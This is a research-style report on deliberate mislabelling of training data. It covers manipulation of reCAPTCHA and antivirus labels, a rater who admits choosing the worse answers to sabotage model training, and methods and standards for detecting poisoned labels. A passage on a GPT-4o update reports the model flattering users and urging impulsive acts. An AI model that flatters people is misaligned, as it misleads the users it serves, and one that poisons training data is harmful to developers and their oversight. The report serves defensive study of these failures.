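Ten times as many false entries produce about a hundred times as many false labels, because two members have to receive the same word by chance. Even 20 million entries would corrupt less than 1% of the words. If the members could have chosen their words, as spammers choose their messages, they could have put two false entries on each and corrupted 100,000 words with the original 200,000 entries, a thousand times as many as with random assignment.

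The real number of false words was probably well below 200,000. When Scott C (2009) asked what had happened, in the discussion thread *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, the reCAPTCHA team replied that the group had typed 200,000 challenges by hand in total. According to Music Machinery, the group gave up on the false word because the poll would close too soon, and concentrated on voting manually. It told members to save time by typing only the control word when they could recognise it. A core of about a dozen people, with some outside help, still managed to restore the message.

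reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, Ben Maurer, added that the service had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. A reader objected that "cabbage" would have served the group just as well. Maurer replied that this was only one of the filters and that a false result was practically impossible even without it. The calculation supports Maurer, since random assignment works the same way whatever the false word is.

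The group discussed its plan openly, so its intent is in little doubt. The evidence that the plan failed comes from the people who ran reCAPTCHA, who had an interest in reassuring their customers and did not publish a check of the transcribed words. But their explanation is plausible, given how few entries the group made.

### Antivirus verdicts that other firms repeated

Antivirus companies label files as malicious or harmless, and they often look at each other's labels. They can do this through VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through many companies' scanners and shows each result. Rivals' labels are useful evidence when tens of thousands of new files arrive every day, but relying on them can also spread one company's false label to the others.

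*On the way to better testing*, an article on Securelist, a site run by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes two tests of how far a deliberately false label can spread. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to list it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then ran a larger test, which it presented to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and repeatedly uploaded all 20. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten falsely listed files.

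Later accounts differ on the number of files. Reuters reported ten harmless files in 2015, while a statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) mentions 20. Both figures fit the original description, because Kaspersky uploaded 20 files but falsely labelled only ten. The security blog KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes the ten files to the German magazine and appears to have merged the two tests.

Kaspersky knew that the labels were false and wanted them to have an effect, so this technically counts as malicious mislabelling, although the purpose was a public demonstration to draw attention to cheap tests of scanners. Some testers used hundreds of thousands of files and could verify only a few, so they classified the rest partly by what other scanners reported. A scanner that correctly passed a harmless file would lose points if enough other scanners had flagged that file.

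WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a response from the rival company ESET, mentions a test that counted a file as malicious if four or more scanners detected it. A harmless file that 14 companies flagged would have met that standard, and scanners that correctly left it unflagged would have scored worse than those that repeated the mistake.

ESET, which was not among the companies that had flagged the files, argued that the figure of 14 made the copying look worse than it was. Several companies had detected only one or two of the files. At least one had called them all "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Some scanners might also have flagged the files independently, using general rules that look for suspicious features. Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive rules of this kind probably explained some of the detections.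 It did not publish the number of detections for the ten files it had left unlabelled, which would have helped to distinguish copying from independent detection.

Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a test without labelling any files as malicious. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified but harmless files and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them almost at once, and half of the products did so a week later. Sharov took this as evidence that many companies follow the market leaders. It also means that a harmless file can be wrongly flagged without anyone deliberately mislabelling it, so we can't attribute all the detections in Kaspersky's test to its false labels.

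The false labels may also have affected more than the ten files. According to ESET, at least two products later flagged a simple "hello world" program built with the same compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET wondered whether a company had reacted to the false labels by creating a rule against files from that compiler. If so, ten false labels had led to a general rule that wrongly flagged other harmless programs. But ESET raised this only as a possibility, and nobody established the cause.

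Kaspersky and ESET soon settled their dispute. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each company agreed that false detections can spread between companies and seriously bias comparative tests. The case is therefore good evidence of copying, though the exact amount is uncertain. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because a company can copy a verdict without training a model on it.

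### An unproven allegation of sabotage

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files. They said this went on for more than ten years, especially between 2009 and 2013, and that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

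The method they described differs from the 2010 test. Engineers would take an important program found on many PCs, insert malicious code, and send the altered version to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival companies would flag the altered file, and if it looked enough like the original, their scanners might flag the original too. The label on the altered file was arguably correct, because the file did contain malicious code. The error would come when a scanner applied the same label to the harmless original.

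Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when someone uploaded manipulated files to VirusTotal and caused several companies to make false detections. It told Reuters that, as a result, it had wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

There is good evidence that somebody carried out attacks of this kind. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's research on malicious software, told Reuters that many customers called in March 2013 because their antivirus program had quarantined code for a printer. He traced the problem to an altered copy of the code after about six hours. In the following months, Microsoft found thousands of other altered files. AVG's former chief technology officer said that waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years and stopped after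 the company introduced special filters.

The evidence about who was responsible is weak. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Batchelder had told staff not to look for the culprit, because fixing the industry's reliance on trust mattered more. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, but according to Kaspersky Lab, it was still unclear in 2015 who was behind them. Sharov, a competitor of Kaspersky's, doubted the accusation. Several companies' experience supports the claim that the attacks happened, but the claim that Kaspersky was responsible depends on two anonymous sources.

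### Paid raters who used AI, and one who chose bad answers

Thousands of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to help OpenAI improve its models. Cox (2026) reports in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of them lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. One contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent dismissal letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said it removes people immediately when it confirms that they have used AI on a task.

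These contractors broke a rule about how to produce their ratings, but the ratings may still have been correct, since a chatbot can correctly judge which of two answers is better. If many contractors relied on the same chatbot, their errors could still be systematic, as could those of the raters whose managers told them to consult Gemini. Cox's article doesn't show whether this happened. The contractor who admitted using AI described wanting "a little boost", not wanting to harm a model.

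Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had helped train models for various AI companies. This person said they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random, which is careless rather than malicious.

This is a direct admission from a paid rater, and none of the surveys or interviews with annotators produced one. But it is a single anonymous account, with no count of the false ratings and no independent check of them. The contractor was unsure how much the sabotage mattered, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

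That doubt is reasonable. Suppose this contractor compares pairs of answers, can always tell which is worse, and deliberately chooses the worse one half the time and chooses at random the other half. About 75% of their ratings would be wrong. If they were one of 200 raters with equal workloads and the others were all accurate, they would raise the overall error rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Because they choose bad answers on every subject, their errors would mostly narrow the gaps between scores, as random swaps do. The contractor could do more damage by rating honestly most of the time and saving the false ratings for one subject that few others covered.

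Checks for AI use would probably not catch a rater who reads both answers carefully and then picks the worse one. The internal documents tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and the warning signs include repetitive wording and tasks finished very quickly. Such a rater may show none of these signs.

### Sincere feedback and a withdrawn model

A model can also learn a bad habit from user ratings that nobody has falsified. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively.

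OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

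Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests on prepared questions, with generally good results. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

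The trial with users had a weakness similar to that of a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had also added to the training. If users tend to approve of flattery, their votes will teach a model to flatter and then make that model look better in the trial. The trial also measured other things, such as how people used the model, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed to the favourable result.

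This could have happened without any user lying, and OpenAI has published no evidence that users voted dishonestly. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and most of these users presumably did, but their votes were a misleading measure of what OpenAI wanted from the model. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, so how much the votes contributed remains uncertain.

The problem was discovered much faster than most of the data failures developers have described in interviews. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. The behaviour was easy to notice in ordinary conversation, but a false pattern confined to a rare subject could have lasted much longer.

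### Which cases become public

We know about these cases because somebody noticed the false labels or chose to reveal them. Google could see large bursts of false reports. Anonymous discussed its plan openly, Kaspersky invited journalists to examine its files, and the contractor spoke to a reporter. A small, slow, secret attempt would have been less likely to attract attention, particularly if it worked. We can therefore infer little from the known cases about how often deliberate mislabelling succeeds.

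Most recorded cases involve users or rivals, even excluding sabotage that needs no annotator, such as the poisoned web pages for data scrapers described in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Hired annotators may be less likely to falsify labels because they depend on the work for their income, their employer knows who they are, and they can't create large numbers of extra accounts. But their cases are also less likely to become public. The contractors in Cox's article were not allowed to talk to the press, and a company that finds false labels in its own data has commercial reasons to deal with them quietly.

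Hired annotators could therefore account for slightly fewer of the known cases but far more of the actual ones. Suppose that half of all campaigns by users become public, but only 1% of cases among hired annotators do. If five campaigns and one annotator were known, we would estimate about ten campaigns and a hundred annotators in total. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

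Belief-driven mislabelling is probably the least visible kind, because surveys tend to miss it and it produces no sudden burst of votes. None of the recorded cases is clearly of this kind. But the audits of toxicity data suggest that annotators' beliefs do affect their labels, so the lack of clear cases is only weak evidence that belief-driven mislabelling is rare.

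## Tests of methods for finding and removing deliberate mislabels

To find an error that annotators share, a method has to compare the recorded labels with something else, such as a model's predictions, other annotators' answers or a judgement from outside the project. In the tests below, researchers planted the errors, simulated them or collected them from ordinary annotation, so the results show how well a method handles a pattern of errors, not how well it detects intent.

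### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method later used for the audit of ten test sets. The developer divides the data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and uses it to predict the labels of that part. Every item then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on that item's label. The method uses these predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong. In ImageNet, for example, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". The developer then removes the most suspicious items and trains a new model on the rest.

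Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that errors depend only on an item's true class, which is not the case for the red cars. They consider this assumption reasonable because a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub".

Leaving out part of the data doesn't help detect the mislabelled red cars, because about 80% of red cars are labelled "van" in every part. The standard version of the method flags no red cars. A simpler version flags every item whose label differs from the model's prediction, so it would flag the 100 red cars correctly labelled "car" and miss the 400 labelled "van". If the developer deleted the flagged images and retrained, every remaining red car would be labelled "van", and the model would predict "van" for red cars with certainty. Cleaning the test set in the same way would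 raise the faulty model's measured accuracy from 99% to 100%.

Some versions rank the labels by how improbable they are and let a person decide. This works better in the idealised example, where the model is confident about everything except red cars. The 100 correct labels for red cars would come first, followed by the 400 wrong ones, so a reviewer would see only red cars at the top of the list. Real models are also less confident about blurred or unusual images, so these would be mixed in with the red cars. If all the annotators shared the belief, the model would be as confident about red cars as about anything else, and they wouldn't stand out in the ranking.

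### Benchmarks of error detection

In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) compared confident learning with three other methods on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They planted errors at rates of up to 40%. Confident learning consistently did worst. The best method, SimiFeat, compares each label with the labels of the most similar items and needs no trained classifier. All the methods were worse at detecting errors that depended on an item's class or features than errors scattered uniformly. Cleaning the labels with confident learning often made the final classifier worse, while the other methods changed its performance little.

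SimiFeat relies on the assumption that similar items should have the same label. The images most similar to a red car are other red cars, most of them labelled "van", so SimiFeat too would flag the correct labels as errors.

Confident learning did better in newer tests. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it separated wrong from right labels in CIFAR-10 about as well as a newer method, the label-swap audit. A randomly chosen wrong label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one at least 96.7% of the time. The difference from AQuA may be partly due to settings, since Goswami and colleagues deliberately avoided extensive tuning. On CIFAR-100 with real annotator errors, confident learning estimated that 34.7% of the labels were wrong, when the true figure was 41.3%.

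Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, let each method select as many items for inspection as there were wrong labels, so a perfect method would miss none. No method did best in every test. The most consistent one averages the model's predictions over all of training and measures how far the recorded class falls below the highest-scoring other class. It relies on the fact that networks usually fit isolated errors late. The table compares it with a common version of confident learning.

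| Dataset and errors | Wrong labels | Missed by averaging | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, errors spread over all classes | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, each class mistaken for one other | 20% | 18% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, several annotators' labels combined | 9% | 23% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, annotators' worst labels | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 28% | 38% |
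| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 35% | 45% |

The first two rows have the same number of errors, but confident learning missed more than four times as many when all the errors in each class had the same wrong label. Annotators who share a belief also tend to favour one wrong label. But the planted errors fell on random items within each class. If they had all fallen on a recognisable group of items, the network would probably have learned them early, and averaging would have lost its advantage too.

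The gap between planted and real errors also appears in object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object and name it. Earlier work had mostly tested error-finding methods on planted errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several methods on real errors, and all of them performed poorly.

### A dataset checked by hand

In most tests on real errors, experts check only the labels that a method has flagged. Goswami and colleagues point out that this shows how many of the flags are right but not how many errors the method missed. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, could measure both because their team inspected all 400,000 labels in a dataset, which took seven student volunteers about two years.

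RVL-CDIP contains scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The review found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and that the errors were highly systematic. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the team moved to another category, 84% were memos.

Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the 40,000 test documents, using eleven models. The review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful, but the method estimated only 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged just 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels, and the most accurate model found the fewest. Larson and Leach explain that the errors recur in the same direction throughout the dataset, so a model learns them and becomes confident in the wrong labels.

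Ranking the documents from most to least suspicious worked better, but still not well. A reviewer who started at the top and inspected as many documents as there were bad labels would have found 35% to 40% of the bad labels. On Pickler and colleagues' measure, the share of errors missed, that is at least 60%, whereas the version of confident learning in the table above missed at most 45% of real errors.

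The original dataset had no written definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and another team might have drawn some boundaries differently. About half of the errors were documents that fitted none of the 16 categories, but confident learning was hardly better at finding the mislabelled documents that did fit one. Nothing suggests that anyone mislabelled these documents deliberately, but the study is the best available evidence of how a detector trained on the same labels misses a large, consistent error.

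### Gold questions and estimates of reliability

Other methods look for unreliable annotators rather than improbable labels. Testing annotators with gold questions, which have known answers, assumes that their mistakes on these questions are representative of their other work. Suppose a project gives each annotator 20 gold questions, chosen at random from the vehicle images, and requires 18 correct answers. Someone who calls every red car a van but makes no other mistakes will fail only if at least three of the 20 images show red cars. The chance of that is about 8%. Five gold questions on red cars would catch this annotator unless they recognised the test, but the project would have to think of including them.

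In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate annotators' reliability without known answers. Chew and colleagues describe it as estimating the true labels and reliability jointly. A program can start from the majority vote, measure how often each annotator departs from it, and take a new vote that gives more weight to reliable annotators. It then repeats the measuring and voting until the results settle. Under the model, an annotator's chance of error depends only on the true class, and annotators make their errors independently.

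Suppose five people label 10,000 vehicles, 500 of which are red cars, and three of the five call every red car a van. The majority vote then labels all 500 red cars as vans. Judged against that vote, the three mistaken annotators are right 100% of the time and the two correct ones only 95%. The next vote gives the mistaken annotators more weight, so the labels stay wrong. If only one of the five called red cars vans, the same procedure would correctly identify that person as less reliable.

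*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several voting methods on a simulated pool of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two methods that estimated probabilities kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the pool, though the results became more erratic. A weighted vote did worse than a simple majority once saboteurs reached about 30%, even though honest workers still outnumbered them.

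### Guarantees against colluding annotators

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the annotators to mislabel any items they like and to coordinate perfectly. Their method uses the rate at which pairs of annotators agree. For two annotators j and k with overall error rates ε_j and ε_k, it is

P(agree) = 1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_jε_k + 2c_jk

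The last term, c_jk, is the covariance of the two annotators' error probabilities, which measures how much they tend to err on the same items. It is zero for an honest annotator with the same error rate on every item.

Two people who each mislabel 5% of the vehicles will agree on 90.5% of them if their mistakes are independent, but on 100% if their only mistake is that both call every red car a van. In the formula, the extra 9.5 percentage points come from the covariance, which is 0.0475. Unusually high agreement, which most quality checks count as good, can therefore be a sign of collusion.

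The program is given only the agreement rates, so it has to work out the error rates and covariances together. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that there is only one solution if at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators (seven out of ten, or 52 out of 100) are honest, have constant error rates and are right more than half the time. They also construct a case where exactly half are honest and there are two solutions, and either half could be the honest one. In their experiments on simulated and real data, the method clearly outperformed existing ones when adversaries were present.

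The guarantee does not cover the vehicle project, because 80% of its annotators hold the false belief. It can also fail when most annotators are honest, because honest people make more mistakes on hard items, and those who mislabel the same ambiguous items would look as though they were colluding.

The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) can in principle work even if all but K² of the annotators are adversaries, where K is the number of classes. With two classes and 100 annotators, it could tolerate up to 96 adversaries. However, the honest annotators must still fit Dawid and Skene's model, and according to the paper, the number tolerated in practice depends on what additional information the method uses.

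Having a trusted person check some items can also remove the need for an honest majority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider workers who rate the quality of n items. An unknown fraction α of them is reliable, the rest may do anything, and the manager can rate a few items personally. The aim is to select nearly all the good items while letting in at most a fraction ε of bad ones. If β is the fraction of good items, the required number of ratings, apart from logarithmic factors, grows in proportion to

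1/(βε²) for the manager, and 1/(βα³ε⁴) for each worker

Neither number depends on the size of the dataset. But a rare error requires a small ε, and lowering ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the manager's work by about 100 and each worker's by about 10,000. The result also concerns judging quality, not choosing among classes, so it doesn't directly show how much work it would take to find the red cars.

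### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can find the correct answer even when only a minority gives it. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than predicted.

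Suppose that 80% of annotators call a red car a van. They predict that 95% of people will say "van". The other 20% know about the mistaken belief and predict 85%. The average prediction is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%

Only 80% actually say "van", which is less than predicted, while "car" gets 20% instead of the predicted 7%. The rule correctly picks "car".

Other predictions lead to the wrong answer, even though the votes are the same:

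| Prediction of "van" by those who say "van" | Prediction of "van" by those who say "car" | Average prediction | Actual share | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 93% | 80% | Car |
| 90% | 10% | 74% | 80% | Van |
| 50% | 85% | 57% | 80% | Van |

In the second row, the people who answer correctly don't know that others hold the false belief. This could easily happen when annotators work alone from home. In the third row, saboteurs deliberately understate how popular their answer is. The rule depends on honest predictions and on the minority knowing it is one.

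Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. This is encouraging for correcting mistaken beliefs, but the participants had no reason to sabotage the answers. Annotators would have to make a prediction as well as choose a label, so a developer might use the rule only on disputed items.

### Relabelling by independent people

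If people who do not share the belief label some of the items again, they can find the error without relying on the original annotators. The simplest approach is to relabel a random sample. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n items is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 4% of the labels are wrong, a developer who checks 74 items at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. But one wrong label could be a slip. Finding at least three might reveal that they all involve red cars, and the developer needs to check 156 items for a 95% chance of finding that many.

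Rare errors require much larger samples. If red cars made up 0.1% of a very large dataset and 80% of them were mislabelled, the developer would need to relabel about 3,700 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of finding a single error. Someone who already suspected red cars would need to relabel only three of them for a 99% chance.

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular pattern could group the images by colour, size or background and check the labels of a few from each group. Three images from each of 100 groups would mean checking 300 labels. This would probably reveal the problem if red cars formed a group of their own, but not if the grouping ignored colour.

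Sampling can also miss patterns that are clear only across many documents. Larson and his co-workers had earlier sampled 1,000 training documents from each category of RVL-CDIP and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, leaving aside documents with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It also revealed that press releases appeared in both the news and presentation categories, an imbalance the team noticed only after seeing large parts of both.

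These calculations assume that the new annotators always recognise a wrong label. If they came from the same pool, in which 80% hold the false belief, only 20% of them would notice a mislabelled red car. The developer would then need about 370 random items instead of 74 for a 95% chance that someone objected to a wrong label.

### Limits on contributors and release tests

Experts can't check every label in a system that learns from users' votes. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. A provider could cap the number of examples per user, or give less weight to each further example from the same person. Both methods assume that the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person or group. A spammer who casts one vote from each of 3,000 accounts stays under any cap per account. Caps also don't help when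 most contributors share the belief behind the mislabels.

Bursztein also suggests comparing a new model with the previous one before release, for example by running both on the same traffic. Suppose the previous vehicle model was correct and the new one calls red cars vans. They would disagree on 5% of the images, and anyone who looked at those images would see that they all showed red cars. But if the previous model had learned the same error from the same annotators, the two would agree on every image and the comparison would miss it.

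The final safeguard is a golden dataset, Bursztein's term for a curated set of attacks and normal content that a model must classify correctly before release. Unlike a random test set, it can include many examples of a rare but important case. Its value depends on who labels it and whether it includes the affected group. Bursztein recommends these measures based on experience at Google but gives no figures on how well they work.

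### Language models as checkers

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that relabelling data with a language model costs 100 to 1,000 times less than relabelling it with people. A language model that has never trained on a dataset's labels also brings in outside information, so it would presumably recognise a red car as a car however the annotators had labelled it.

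Nahum and colleagues checked 160 items from each of four datasets in which annotators had judged whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four language models, including GPT-4, judged each item under four differently worded instructions, and the team averaged the results. If the average answer differed from the recorded label, two experts judged the item without seeing either answer. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, the experts agreed with that answer over two thirds of the time.

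When the models agreed with a recorded label, Nahum and colleagues accepted it without asking the experts. The check therefore missed any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators.

Nahum and colleagues also compared nine models on the original and corrected test labels. DeBERTa, which they had trained on other items from the same datasets, ranked second on the original labels but eighth on the corrected ones. On a measure of how well each model separates consistent from inconsistent texts, where 1 is perfect, DeBERTa fell from 0.84 to 0.80 while GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93. This fits the theory that a model trained on faulty labels scores higher on a test set with the same faults. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4 was used to help choose which labels the experts would review, so errors that favoured it were less likely to be corrected.

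The models in that study are old by now, but labels from stronger models still need an independent check. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) examines a dataset whose training and test labels came from the same AI system. A model from a different family relabelled the 1,065 test items, and its labels differed on 37 (3.5%). Where they differed on questions with several options, the second model had often chosen the option most easily confused with the recorded answer, so the disagreements weren't random. The paper estimates that random errors at this rate would lower the accuracy of a model trained on the data by about 0.1 percentage points, while confusions between similar options would lower it by 1.3 points.

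Agreement between the other 1,028 labels doesn't prove they were right, because different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

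This limits the value of adding more checkers. Two models that each miss 20% of a certain kind of error independently will together miss only 4%, but if they miss the same errors, they will together still miss 20%.

Language models are therefore most useful for finding mislabels that come from a belief peculiar to one group of annotators, such as the rule about red cars. They may be much less useful when the mislabels come from a prejudice that is common in the models' training text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the models can consistently misjudge certain topics, styles of language or demographic groups. A developer who used one to check toxicity labels on tweets in dialect might only confirm the original annotators' mistake.

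### Repair after discovery

Once someone has found the pattern, the developer can relabel every item in the affected group and retrain the model. Relabelling works better than deletion if the developer finds only some of the wrong labels. Of the 500 red cars, 400 are labelled "van" and 100 "car". Correcting 151 of the wrong labels gives "car" a majority of 251 to 249. A developer who deletes wrong labels instead must remove 301 to give "car" a majority of 100 to 99.

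Partial detection may not be enough for either method. If a detector found 23% of the wrong labels, which is about the best result for confident learning on RVL-CDIP, the developer would correct 92 of the 400. In the training data, 62% of red cars would still be labelled "van", and the model would still misclassify all red cars.

The developer also has to repair the test set. Otherwise the corrected model will score 96% and the faulty one 99%, and the correction will seem to have made the model worse.

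Correcting the labels can help considerably. Larson and Leach retrained their models on corrected labels and tested them on 1,002 documents from outside the archive. Every model's average accuracy, with each category counted equally, improved, by 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Improvement on outside documents is stronger evidence than a higher score on the original test set.

Automatic repair has had smaller effects. Nahum and colleagues either deleted or reversed training labels that contradicted their language models' confident predictions, which improved the final models by up to 4%. Reversing worked better than deleting when the language models were very confident. Deleting or reversing randomly chosen labels did not help, so the gain came from the choice of labels.

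Influence methods, which estimate how much each training item affected a particular prediction, may help a developer trace the labels that caused a failure. Given an image known to show a red car, such a method should point to red cars labelled "van". But if the developer judges influence by accuracy on the original test set, the 400 false labels will seem useful, because removing them lowers the score from 99% to 96%. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) tests these methods only on errors that were not deliberate, so it does not show how well they would find a saboteur's labels.

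A developer could also try to remove the false rule by training the existing model further on correct examples. As the experiments with insecure code showed, this can remove a language model's most obvious misbehaviour but leave some of the original error. The developer should therefore test the model for that error after the further training, using labels from an independent source.

### What standards and law ask for

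The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the current version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) in March 2025. It classifies deliberate changes to training labels as a form of data poisoning and discusses defences, such as cleaning the data and using more robust training methods, along with their limits. The document is voluntary guidance, not a pass-or-fail test for datasets.

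ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, is closer to everyday annotation work. It covers ways to measure data quality, requirements for managing it and a process that includes labelling. The first four parts came out in 2024 and a fifth, on governance, in 2025. Following the standards is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

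Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that learn from data to manage how they collect, label and clean that data, and to look for biases that could harm people. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

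Article 10 does not require the people who label the test data to be different from those who label the training data. A developer could document the guideline, measure agreement and report 99% accuracy on the vehicle images without discovering that every red car had the wrong label.
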